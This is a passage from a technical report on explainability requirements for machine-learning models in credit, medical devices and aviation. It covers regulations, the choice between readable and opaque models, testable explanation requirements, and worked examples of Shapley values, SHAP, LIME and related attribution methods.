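- circuit breakers that stop the model automatically in extreme or unexpected conditions;
- for high-impact uses, readiness to withdraw the model quickly once a flaw appears.

For models that determine a bank's capital, the paper suggests tighter limits. A supervisor could allow complex models only for certain kinds of exposure, or set a stricter minimum on the capital requirement they produce.

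The argument for waivers is that a ban also does harm. A bank that must use a less accurate model will misjudge more borrowers, so being readable does not by itself make a model the safe option. The strength of this argument depends largely on how often banks must choose between accuracy and interpretability. The proposal cites work by OSFI and the Global Risk Institute suggesting that complex models do not always outperform interpretable ones, and in the pneumonia study the readable model scored best. Requiring a comparison with simpler challenger models is therefore the most useful part of the proposal, because it will sometimes show that no waiver is necessary.

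The safeguards can miss the kind of error that explanations are good at finding. The pneumonia model would have passed a repeatability test, since it gave asthma patients a low risk every time. Its outputs were not extreme, so a circuit breaker would not have tripped. Monitoring would have detected the error only after the hospital had started sending asthma patients home and some had died. A supervisor who grants a waiver should at least require the bank to look for such errors in other ways, for example by having experts list unwanted correlations in advance, much as AESIA recommends, and testing the model for each.

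OSFI's E-23 already allows something similar to a waiver, though it does not use that term. An institution may approve a model with known weaknesses if compensating measures are in place or the people responsible justify its use. E-23 does not require the model to outperform a simpler one by any particular margin.

### Reasons for refusing credit

A US lender's strongest duty to explain its decisions comes from consumer law. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles an applicant who is refused credit to a statement of the specific principal reasons. The lender must either include the reasons in its notice of refusal or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards isn't enough. The duty applies whether the lender uses a simple scorecard or a neural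 network.

The official commentary on the regulation requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason even if the applicant would find it puzzling. The European Court of Justice similarly insists on the principles "actually applied", while ISO/IEC TS 6254 allows more freedom in explanations for end users. For example, a US lender can't cite a debt the applicant could pay down in place of a short credit history, even if knowing about the debt would be more useful to the applicant. A counterfactual may be a helpful addition, but it does not by itself identify the principal reasons.

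For credit-scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons. Both look for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. In one, the average comes from applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and in the other from all applicants. The choice can change the answer, as these invented figures show:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
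|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 30 | 28 |
| Existing debt | 30 | 35 | 36 |

This person falls furthest short on credit history (by 15 points) when compared with applicants near the pass mark, but on income (by 20 points) when compared with all applicants. Both comparisons are accurate, so a validation record should state which reference group the lender uses, and a validator should check that the live system uses the same one. If the model doesn't simply add points, the lender also has to show that its method of dividing the score among the factors accurately reflects how the model works.

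The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, addressed complex algorithms in circulars issued in 2022 and 2023. It took the view that a lender cannot excuse vague reasons by saying it doesn't understand its model, or choose the closest reason on the bureau's sample form if that isn't the actual reason. The circulars interpret the regulation and add no duty of their own, so lenders should base their compliance case on the regulation itself. It would still require specific reasons if the bureau withdrew the circulars.

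SR 26-2 is not binding, so a bank may omit interpretability measures from its validation file without breaching the guidance. But if the bank then sends refused applicants the wrong reasons, it has broken the law, and the footnote on violations of law applies.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medical device may go on the American market. In January 2025 it published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommending what manufacturers should submit. On explainability, the draft covers what reviewers need to know about the model and what users need to know about its output. It does not prescribe an explanation technique.

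In the descriptive part of the submission, the manufacturer explains what the AI does in the device, what its inputs and outputs are, who will use it and where it fits into their work. A separate description of the model covers its architecture, its features and how the manufacturer developed it. This description resembles the "general logic" entry in the EU technical file. A reviewer of the pneumonia model would learn that asthma was an input, but not necessarily whether it raised or lowered the prediction.

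The validation part calls for tests on data kept separate from development, with results for relevant subgroups and an indication of their uncertainty. Where a clinician and the device work together, the manufacturer may also need to test them as a team. This can show whether doctors follow or correct wrong outputs, which can't be determined from the model's score alone.

Usability evidence shows whether the intended users can find, understand and apply the information they need. If a device displays the factors behind a risk score, the manufacturer can ask clinicians what they think the display means and what they would do next. The manufacturer still needs a separate test of the display's faithfulness.

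None of these three parts is certain to expose an error like the asthma rule. The draft's recommendations on data are more likely to expose one, because they cover how the manufacturer collected the data and established the correct answers. A clinician reading that information might notice that the outcomes already reflected intensive treatment, and then ask to see how the model handles asthma.

FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers even when final, and the January 2025 text was a draft for comment. But the law requires a manufacturer to give the FDA enough evidence to clear or approve the device. A reviewer who can't tell how a model works or how clinicians will use its output can ask for more information, and the manufacturer has a strong reason to provide it.

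In 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint principles on transparency for machine-learning devices. The principles describe explainability as the degree to which a person can understand an explanation of the model's logic. They list that logic among the information to communicate "when available", which allows for devices whose logic nobody can describe. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities, followed with its own draft, N93, in April 2026. The forum cannot legislate, so its documents take effect only where a national regulator adopts them.

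### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers explainability in more detail than the banking or device regulators do. Its *Concept Paper Issue 2*, published in March 2024, deals with machine-learning systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The paper defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an application produces its results, with the right level of detail and at the right time. It divides explainability by who receives the information.

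The first kind is for developers, certification staff and investigators. The applicant, the company seeking approval, identifies who besides the system's operators needs explanations and what each of them needs. It then documents the methods that will meet those needs.

This part also covers the system's operation after it enters service. The system should monitor whether its inputs and outputs stay within the limits for which the applicant has demonstrated its performance, and it should indicate how confident it is in an output. It must also record enough data for someone to reconstruct its behaviour and its interaction with the crew, because an investigator may need that record months after an accident. Much of this would count as monitoring or traceability in other fields, so an aviation file with extensive explainability evidence may contain few explanations of the kind a bank validator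 would expect.

Operational explainability, the second kind, is for the people using the system, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. For each output that matters to their task, the applicant decides whether they need an explanation. Where they do, the objectives cover four matters:

- **Clarity and relevance.** The user must be able to understand the explanation and use it to judge whether the output is appropriate.
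- **Level of detail.** This should suit the task, the situation and the user's expertise, and the user should be able to ask for more.
- **Timing.** The explanation has to arrive when the user can act on it.
- **Validity.** The applicant needs measurements, or an estimate of uncertainty, to show that the explanation holds.

When a cockpit assistant recommends an airport for an emergency diversion, a pilot with two minutes to decide may need only the runway length, the weather and the remaining fuel. The engineer who approved the assistant needs to know how it weighs those factors across thousands of flights. A pilot short of time might also accept an explanation that had little to do with the recommendation. The validity objective addresses this risk, which the EU AI Act's provisions on interpreting outputs leave largely implicit.

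The concept paper is non-binding guidance. In November 2025, EASA published *NPA 2025-07*, a notice of proposed amendment that turned much of this work into draft specifications, with acceptable means of compliance. These means are one recognised way to meet a requirement, and an applicant may propose another if it can show an equivalent result. EASA planned a second proposal to bring the specifications into the rules for particular parts of aviation. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to certified aircraft, but EU lawmakers have to take its requirements for high-risk systems into account when they make aviation rules.

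| Sector | Duty | Evidence | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banks, SR 26-2 | Assess conceptual soundness | Review of theory, or alternatives such as interpretability measures or benchmarking | Not enforceable; excludes generative and agentic AI |
| US lenders, Regulation B | Give specific principal reasons for refusing credit | Reasons that match the factors actually scored | Binding law |
| Canadian banks and insurers, E-23 | Set explainability requirements and review the model against them | Independent review suited to the intended use | Supervisory expectation from 1 May 2027 |
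| UK banks, SS1/23 | Count poor explainability towards model risk | Risk tier, independent validation and annual self-assessment | Supervisory expectation |
| US medical devices, FDA draft | Describe the model and show that users understand its output | Model description, performance tests and usability results | Non-binding guidance on a statutory submission |
| EU aviation, EASA | Explain the system separately to specialists and to operators | Documented methods, recorded data and valid explanations for users | Guidance, with specifications proposed in 2025 |

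## Turning an explanation duty into a requirement that can be tested

Most regulatory documents don't specify how to evaluate explainability or which metrics to use, as Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transparent AI*. Nobody can test whether a system is "sufficiently transparent" without a more specific definition, so someone first has to turn the duty into a requirement that the system can meet or fail.

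A hypothetical lender uses a model to estimate the probability that an applicant will default. Its inputs are the applicant's debt ratio (debt payments as a share of income), number of late payments and account age. The model uses boosted trees, which means it adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, each new one trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. If the estimate is above a cut-off, the system recommends refusal and a loan officer reviews the case.

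### Six decisions to make before testing

Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, define an explanation as information that helps a member of a target group understand something, in a given context and for a given goal. A requirement that omits the reader or the goal leaves the tester to guess them. The lender can avoid this by working through six steps:

1. Name the reader and the decision they must take. Here a loan officer decides whether to confirm a refusal and which reasons to give the applicant.
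2. State the question the explanation must answer. The officer needs to know which factor did most to raise this applicant's estimated risk.
3. Choose local or global scope. The officer's question concerns one applicant, so the explanation is local.
4. Choose a method, which can be a readable model or a post hoc technique. This lender uses feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to an output.
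5. Fix the measure, the threshold and the sample. A team that waits for the results can always find a threshold that it has passed.
6. Name the person who signs. Developers may run the tests, but someone independent of them should approve the plan and the result.

The lender can collect the officers' questions before it has a working product. In *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs*, Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues (2027) gave 13 employees of one company step-by-step descriptions of tasks in two programs and asked them to note where they needed an explanation. The employees noted 153 needs, 105 about a program the company had recently introduced and 48 about Microsoft Teams, which they already used daily. Only 67 of the 153 concerned the system's behaviour. Most of the rest were about how to operate the software or what its terms meant, which a feature attribution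 would not explain. The study was small and neither program was a credit model, so the lender should check its list again once officers have a prototype.

### The case for readable models

Choosing a method starts with deciding between a model that people can read and an opaque one with post hoc explanations. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for readable models wherever a decision deeply affects someone's life.

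Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. With properly prepared data whose features have a natural meaning, as late payments do, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. Interpretability can even improve accuracy, because people who understand a model notice faults in the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly.

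If a post hoc explanation were completely faithful to the model, it would equal the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which. Even an explanation that reproduces every output may rely on different features. For example, a model might predict re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data Rudin studied, so an explanation based on race could match the predictions fairly well even though the model never used race.

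Rudin also discusses COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It takes more than 130 inputs, but on data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as three readable rules based on age, sex and prior offences. This is good evidence that the courts don't need COMPAS, but weaker evidence about boosted trees, since COMPAS is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret. According to Rudin, its documentation suggests that people could read it if the owner published it.

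Rudin's objection about faithfulness is strongest against a second model that imitates the first. A feature attribution has a narrower purpose, and it can identify the correct main reason for a refusal even if it leaves out most of the model. The lender can also measure how often it gets that reason wrong. This doesn't fully answer Rudin, though, because a low error rate doesn't help an applicant who receives a wrong reason.

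Readable models can also require more computing and expert time. Rudin accepts this but argues that in high-stakes decisions the extra work costs less than a flawed model. A harder obstacle is that companies earn money from secret models, and Rudin sees policy as the only way around this.

The accuracy argument is weaker for images and speech, where the raw inputs are pixels or sound samples with no individual meaning. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, makes a similar distinction in its guidance page *Task 3*. It accepts that the most effective methods for classifying images or recognising speech are likely to be opaque, but advises organisations to prioritise an interpretable model and avoid black boxes when they use data on people's behaviour and social characteristics. The lender's three inputs are data of this second kind.

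### What readability costs in accuracy

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, compared 16 methods on 51 sets of tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns like a loan file. One method was the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model of the same form as the pneumonia GA2M. Another was LightGBM, a widely used program for boosted trees. These are the AUCs on three credit datasets after tuning, the search for each method's best settings:

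| Dataset | Records | Logistic regression | EBM | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiveMeSomeCredit | 150,000 | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.866 |
| Credit card default | 30,000 | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.785 |
| credit-g | 1,000 | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.792 |

An AUC difference of 0.001 means one more correctly ranked pair of borrowers in 1,000. The EBM therefore ranked one or two fewer pairs per 1,000 correctly than LightGBM on the larger datasets, and ten fewer on credit-g. Scores on credit-g varied by about 0.02 between splits of the data, so a lender with 1,000 records would learn little from a single comparison. With default settings, the EBM instead scored higher on credit-g, at 0.790 against 0.771 for LightGBM. A developer could make either model look better by tuning only that one.

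The gap was much wider on some other tasks. The EBM's typical error was 17 per cent larger than LightGBM's on diamond prices and 32 per cent larger on aerofoil noise. On medical insurance costs, the EBM's error was slightly smaller.

Broader comparisons also find that readable models are not generally less accurate. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between predictive performance and interpretability. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type of model was consistently better. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested a new additive model with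 pairwise terms on 300 datasets. It ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at predicting categories.

Dimitriadis and colleagues also held back whole regions of the input data from training and tested on them. The additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of 22 datasets, although two datasets account for over 60 per cent of the average advantage. The relationship between inputs and outcome stayed the same in these tests. That relationship can change in a recession, when the same debt ratio can lead to more defaults, so a lender can't assume the advantage would hold.

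Since 2025 the strongest opaque competitors have been tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on large numbers of tables. *TabAbax* (2026) includes a TabArena leaderboard of 99 methods. The leader, Kumo-Tabular, has an Elo rating of 1,957, against about 1,410 for tuned and ensembled LightGBM. That gap implies that Kumo-Tabular would win about 96 per cent of head-to-head comparisons with LightGBM. But Elo ignores the size of each win. On credit card default in the 2025 results, the foundation model TabICL scored 0.788, only 0.005 above the tuned EBM.

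An additive model is not necessarily readable. The one that Dimitriadis and colleagues tested has a graph for every pair of inputs, which would mean 190 pair graphs for 20 inputs, and some of its curves bend sharply where there are no data. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves EBMs learn are often too irregular for a practitioner to check against knowledge of the field. Koike's alternative restricts each pair graph to a simple shape, and on six datasets it was about as accurate as standard additive models without pairwise terms. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) shows that different algorithms for additive models can give different insights, so a validator still has to check whether a readable graph describes borrowers correctly.

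On credit data, the evidence mostly supports Rudin's view on accuracy. The results for diamonds and aerofoils show why a lender still needs to run the comparison on its own data.

### Asking for a simpler challenger

Rudin suggests two rules. The stricter one would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model with the same performance existed. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates this as a requirement that the deployer prove no readable model of similar accuracy exists. Trying several models and failing would not prove that. The weaker rule would require an organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods are. A validator can apply the weaker rule without a law by asking the developers for a challenger, which is a simpler model for the same task.

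The request should state that the challenger is the simpler model, because some organisations use the word the other way round. The ICO applies it to opaque models that banks and insurers run beside a readable one for comparison. The request should also settle four points:

- **Which models to try.** On GiveMeSomeCredit, LightGBM beat logistic regression by 0.025 but the EBM by only 0.001. A developer who compares boosted trees with logistic regression alone will make their complexity look far more useful than it is. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found a predictable order for quantities, with EBMs among the leaders, but not for categories. Default is a category, so the developers should try more than one method.
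- **Equal conditions.** All models need the same training data, held-out cases and tuning effort.
- **The margin.** Before seeing results, the lender decides what gain would justify an opaque model. Defaults avoided per 1,000 loans, at the lender's usual approval rate, are easier to judge than AUC.
- **A reading of the challenger.** Credit experts should examine its graphs even if it loses. It may reveal a fault in the data that the opaque model has learned too, as the rule learner did with asthma.

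*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model, moving to an additive one and measuring performance at each level of complexity. Developers can then compare the models during development, while the model is still easy to change.

With only three inputs, the lender's boosted trees have little room to outperform an additive model with pairwise terms, which would need three curves and three pair graphs. That model could represent any pattern except one that depends on all three inputs at once, for instance if late payments mattered only for people with both high debt and a new account. The lender could also keep its boosted trees but limit each one to two levels of splits, as *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) favours. Such trees can't combine more than two inputs in one effect, so their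 sum can also be broken down into curves and pair graphs.

If the opaque model outperforms the simpler models by more than the margin, its owner should write and sign a justification. This would give the size of the gain and its uncertainty, the pattern that the simpler models miss (if known), the extra tests the opaque model needs, and a date for repeating the comparison. If the gain is below the margin, the lender should use the simpler model. In the EU, the same document could serve as the trade-off entry in the technical file. It would also provide the comparison with simpler models that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want before a supervisor grants a waiver.

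### Three requirements for the credit model

Suppose the lender found a pattern involving all three inputs, and the boosted trees avoided enough defaults to clear the margin. The validator accepts the justification, and the lender now needs requirements for its explanations. These requirements define the main reason as the feature with the largest attribution towards default.

| Property | Badly written | Testable |
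|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The system shall use SHAP to provide accurate explanations. | For each of 200 held-out applicants, removing the features one at a time must reproduce the attribution ranking. |
| Stability | Explanations shall be robust and consistent. | The main reason must agree between two runs with different background data for at least 95 per cent of the same 200 applicants. |
| Comprehension | Loan officers shall find the explanations clear and helpful. | Each of 20 loan officers must identify the main reason correctly for at least nine of ten applicants. |

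The badly written faithfulness requirement names a tool, so the lender could claim to meet it by installing that tool. The testable version compares the attributions with what the model does. The tester replaces an applicant's late payments with values from other applicants, records how far the estimated probability of default falls on average, restores the original value and repeats this for the other two features. If replacing the late payments lowers the estimate by 11 percentage points, replacing the debt ratio lowers it by 6 and replacing the account age lowers it by 2, the attributions must rank the features in that order.

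This strict threshold allows no mismatches. Removing one feature at a time can give misleading results when features work together, so the validator should investigate a mismatch before concluding that the explanation is wrong. The plan should also state in advance how to treat near-ties.

"Robust and consistent" doesn't specify what may change between runs or how much disagreement is acceptable. In the testable version, the lender computes the attributions against two different sets of reference cases, called background data. Both sets should be random samples from the same group of applicants, because a different reference group can legitimately change the main reason, as in the Regulation B example.

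With a sample of 200, a 95 per cent threshold allows the main reason to change for up to ten applicants. Agreement for exactly 190 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 91 to 97 per cent. To be confident that the true rate is above 95 per cent, the lender would need agreement for at least 196. The ten changes could also all fall among refused applicants, where they do most harm. If the lender refuses one applicant in five, a random sample of 200 contains about 40 refusals, and a quarter of those could have an unstable main reason without breaching the threshold. The validator should therefore report agreement for refused applicants separately. Where two factors are nearly tied, the refusal letter can list both.

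The badly written comprehension requirement relies on officers' opinions, and officers may like an explanation they have misread. In the test, officers see the same display they use in their daily work and say which factor raised the applicant's estimated risk most. Ramachandram and colleagues cite research in which experts trusted explanations that matched their prior knowledge, while laypeople relied more on faithfulness. An officer who expects late payments to be the main reason might give that answer without reading the display, so account age should be the main reason in several of the ten cases.

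An answer in this test is correct if it matches the displayed reason, even if that reason is not true of the model, so a pass can't make up for a failure on faithfulness. The head of validation should draw the 200 applicants and sign the plan before the developers see any results. Any later change to a threshold needs a date, a reason and a new signature.

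## Explaining predictions from tabular data

The lender's requirements for its credit model refer to attributions but do not specify how to calculate them. A validator has to know the method, because two programs can both work correctly and still give different main reasons for the same applicant's prediction. Much attribution software for tabular data is based on Shapley values, a method that the economist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a game. In a credit model, the features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between one applicant's prediction and the average prediction.

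### A Shapley value by hand

Suppose the lender's model predicts a default risk of 0.10 on average and 0.34 for one particular applicant. The lender wants to divide the difference of 0.24 among debt ratio (D), late payments (L) and account age (A). To do this it needs the model's estimate when only some of the applicant's features are known. These are invented figures:

| Known features | Estimated risk |
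|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| D | 0.16 |
| L | 0.20 |
| A | 0.11 |
| D and L | 0.32 |
| D and A | 0.17 |
| L and A | 0.22 |
| D, L and A | 0.34 |

The contribution of the debt ratio depends on what the model already knows. If the debt ratio comes first, it raises the estimate from 0.10 to 0.16, a step of 0.06. If it comes after late payments, it raises the estimate from 0.20 to 0.32, which is twice as much. Neither order has a better claim than the other, so Shapley's rule takes the average over all of them. Three features can arrive in six orders:

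| Order | Step for D | Step for L | Step for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, L, A | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| D, A, L | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| L, D, A | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| L, A, D | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| A, D, L | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| A, L, D | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.135 | 0.015 |

The attributions are therefore 0.09 for debt ratio, 0.135 for late payments and 0.015 for account age, and they add up to 0.24. Late payments are the main reason for the high estimate.

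For n features, the attribution for feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the estimate when the model knows only those features. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For the debt ratio, the four possible sets are none, L, A, and L with A, so the calculation is:

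φ_D = ⅓ × 0.06 + ⅙ × 0.12 + ⅙ × 0.06 + ⅓ × 0.12 = 0.09

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with all of the following properties:

- The attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average.
- Two features that add the same amount to every combination receive equal attributions.
- A feature that adds nothing to any combination receives zero.
- If a model's output is the sum of two smaller models' outputs, each attribution is the sum of the attributions in the smaller models.

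Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied Shapley values to machine learning under the name SHAP. They showed that only one solution in a broad class of attribution methods meets three conditions, which are worded differently from Shapley's. *Explainable AI in Credit Risk Management* (2021) lists them as local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy requires the attributions to add up. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, the attribution for that feature can't fall.

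The rule splits joint effects equally between features. The debt ratio alone adds 0.06 and late payments alone add 0.10, but together they add 0.22, so each feature gets half of the extra 0.06. The equal split is a convention, and a credit expert might reasonably object that high debt matters only because this applicant also pays late.

Readers can also easily misread an attribution as the effect of removing a feature. Subtracting the debt ratio's 0.09 from 0.34 gives 0.25, but the estimate without the debt ratio is 0.22. A loan officer would be wrong to tell this applicant that average debt would have lowered the risk to 25 per cent.

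### What the software approximates

The hand calculation used eight combinations of features. The number doubles with each new feature, so a model with 20 features has more than a million. Kernel SHAP runs the model on a sample of the combinations and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. The regression coefficients approximate the Shapley values. The method works with any model the lender can query, but its estimates vary with the sample.

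Some kinds of model have faster methods. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate Shapley values exactly. *PSD2 Explainable AI Model for Credit Scoring* (2020) used TreeSHAP on a boosted-tree credit model, and the method would suit the lender's model too. *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) used Deep SHAP, a fast approximation for neural networks, to explain a model that included a network with five hidden layers.

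"Exact" here means only that the program used every combination of features rather than a sample. It still had to estimate the model's prediction when a feature such as the debt ratio is left out. An ordinary credit model can't process an application with a missing value, so the software fills the gap with values from background data and averages the resulting predictions. With 100 past applicants as background data, it estimates v(L) by running the model on 100 cases that combine this applicant's late payments with the other people's debt ratios and account ages. For three features and 100 background cases, the whole calculation takes at most 800 model runs.

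Units can also cause confusion. For boosted trees that predict a yes-or-no outcome, SHAP software usually explains the log-odds by default, since the trees' outputs add up on that scale. An attribution of 0.5 means the log-odds rise by 0.5. An officer who takes it to mean 50 percentage points will badly misread the display, and a test of whether the attributions add up to the predicted probability will fail even though the software is working.

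### Breaking or keeping correlations

When the software fills in an unknown feature, it can draw the value from all background applicants, which breaks the correlations between features, or only from those who resemble the applicant in the known features, which keeps them. Shapley's properties hold for any v(S), so they don't determine which option to use.

A smaller example shows how much can depend on it. A model estimates the default risk at 0.30 for applicants who missed a payment in the past year and 0.10 for everyone else. The data also include whether each applicant has an overdraft, but the model ignores this. Half of all applicants missed a payment, so the average estimate is 0.20. Half have an overdraft, and nine in ten of these missed a payment, compared with one in ten of those without one. The applicant whose prediction is being explained has an overdraft and missed a payment.

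| | Correlations broken | Correlations kept |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate knowing nothing | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Knowing only the missed payment | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Knowing only the overdraft | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Knowing both | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Attribution to the missed payment | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Attribution to the overdraft | 0 | 0.04 |

When the calculation keeps the correlations between inputs, the overdraft gets 40 per cent of the total, although the model never uses it. Someone with an overdraft is more likely to have missed a payment, so knowing about the overdraft raises the expected prediction from 0.20 to 0.28. The calculation is correct, but it measures how informative the overdraft is about the prediction rather than how the model uses it.

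When a US lender explains a refusal in a letter, it should use a method that breaks the correlations between inputs, because Regulation B requires the letter to give factors the lender actually scored. If the method kept the correlations, the letter could cite an overdraft that played no part in the decision. Keeping them is more useful for checking whether a score carries information about something the developers left out, such as an applicant's district.

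Breaking correlations also creates applicants who could hardly exist, such as someone with a dozen late payments on a two-month-old account. The training data contained no such cases, so the model's predictions for them can be close to arbitrary, and these predictions affect the attributions for real applicants. Alonso and Carbó (2022), in *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions*, point out that SHAP and permutation importance both shuffle values as if features were independent, so their accuracy varies when features are strongly correlated. One remedy they describe is to explain a group of correlated features as a single feature. For example, a lender that records both total debt and card balance could report one attribution for indebtedness.

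A developer can change this setting without noticing. In the widely used SHAP package for Python, TreeSHAP breaks the correlations between features if the user supplies background data. If the user omits it, TreeSHAP uses the number of training cases that went down each branch of the trees, which partly preserves the correlations. Leaving out one argument can therefore change the reasons in a refusal letter. The validation record should state how the software treated correlations, along with the background data, the output scale, the software version and the model version. The model version matters because retraining on the same data can change the ranking of features. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) studies this by comparing the rankings from 100 credit card models that differ only in their random seeds.

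### LIME, permutation importance and effect plots

Shapley values divide a single prediction among its input features. Averaging their absolute values over many applicants also ranks the features globally. Other methods suit other questions, and some need far fewer model runs. The run counts below assume 1,000 held-out applicants.

| Method | Question | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Which features move the prediction for people close to this applicant? | About 5,000 runs per applicant |
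| Permutation importance | How much does the model's accuracy depend on this feature? | 10,000 runs per feature for ten shuffles |
| Partial dependence | How does the average prediction change over the feature's range? | 20,000 runs per feature for 20 values |
| Accumulated local effects | How does the prediction change for people who are already near each value? | 2,000 runs per feature |
| Counterfactual | What change would have altered this decision? | Hundreds to thousands of runs per applicant |

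LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, imitates the model in the neighbourhood of one case:

1. Create several thousand altered copies of the applicant's data.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the applicant.
4. Fit a simple linear model to the weighted predictions and report its coefficients.

The weak point is that there is no natural choice for the size of the neighbourhood. Boosted trees make this worse because their predictions change in steps. Suppose the estimate jumps from 0.10 to 0.30 when the debt ratio passes 40 per cent, and the applicant's ratio is 42 per cent. If nearly all the weight falls on copies with ratios between 41 and 43 per cent, LIME will show no effect from debt. A wider neighbourhood includes the step, so debt appears important. A validator should ask for the neighbourhood setting and a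 measure of how well the linear model fits, since a poor fit means the coefficients describe very little of the original model's behaviour.

LIME and SHAP can rate different features as most important. On German credit data, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that three SHAP methods agreed on the ten most important features, but only six of these were among LIME's top features. The SHAP methods' agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because all three estimate the same quantity. Despite estimating the same quantity, two of them gave only seven features the same rank.

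Permutation importance is simpler. The validator scores the model on held-out applicants, shuffles the values in one column, such as late payments, among those applicants, and scores the model again. If the AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.72, the importance of late payments is 0.08. Repeating the shuffle several times shows how much this figure varies by chance.

As *Predicting Consumer Default* explains, permutation importance measures the loss of performance when a feature is shuffled, whereas a SHAP ranking orders features by the size of their attributions. If a feature has large SHAP values but shuffling it on held-out data does not reduce accuracy, the model's predictions may depend heavily on noise fitted in training.

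Permutation importance doesn't show the direction of an effect or explain a single decision. It also treats any pattern that holds in the test data as useful, including the misleading asthma pattern in the pneumonia records. When two features carry much the same information, the model may rely a little on each, so both look unimportant even if the model would perform badly without the pair. SHAP rankings can also divide importance among correlated features.

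A validator can draw a partial dependence plot to see the direction of an effect. Software sets the debt ratio of every held-out applicant to 10 per cent and averages the predictions, repeats this for 15 per cent, 20 per cent and so on, then joins the averages into a curve. For an additive model without pair terms, the curve on the log-odds scale has the same shape as the model's own graph for that feature.

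A partial dependence curve shows an average, so it can hide opposite effects. If a longer account history lowers the estimate by 0.04 for half of the applicants and raises it by 0.04 for the other half, the curve is flat. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention among the visual methods, draw a separate line for each applicant, which shows the two groups. ICE plots need no model runs beyond those used for the partial dependence curve.

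Partial dependence also ignores correlations between features, so it includes unrealistic cases such as two-month-old accounts with a dozen late payments. Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots avoid most of these cases. The software divides the range of late payments into intervals and uses only the people inside each one. For people with two to four late payments, it runs the model with the count set to two and then to four, keeps their other features unchanged, and averages the difference in predictions. If the average prediction rises by 0.05 from two to four late payments and by 0.03 from four to six, the curve rises by 0.08 from two to six.

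However, each step in an ALE curve comes from different people. The applicants with five late payments may have older accounts than those with three, so the climb of 0.08 doesn't predict what would happen to one person who went from two late payments to six. The curve can also look jagged if the intervals contain few people. Wider intervals smooth it but may hide a real jump.

### Counterfactual explanations

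A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have altered the decision. If x is the applicant's data, f is the model and c is the cut-off for refusal, the software searches for a new set of values x′ that solves:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) < c

Someone has to define the function d, which measures the size of a change. Depending on the definition, one fewer late payment might count as a larger or smaller change than a five-point drop in the debt ratio. Developers often divide each change by the typical spread of that feature among applicants, but this statistical convention has little to do with how hard the change would be for a person to make.

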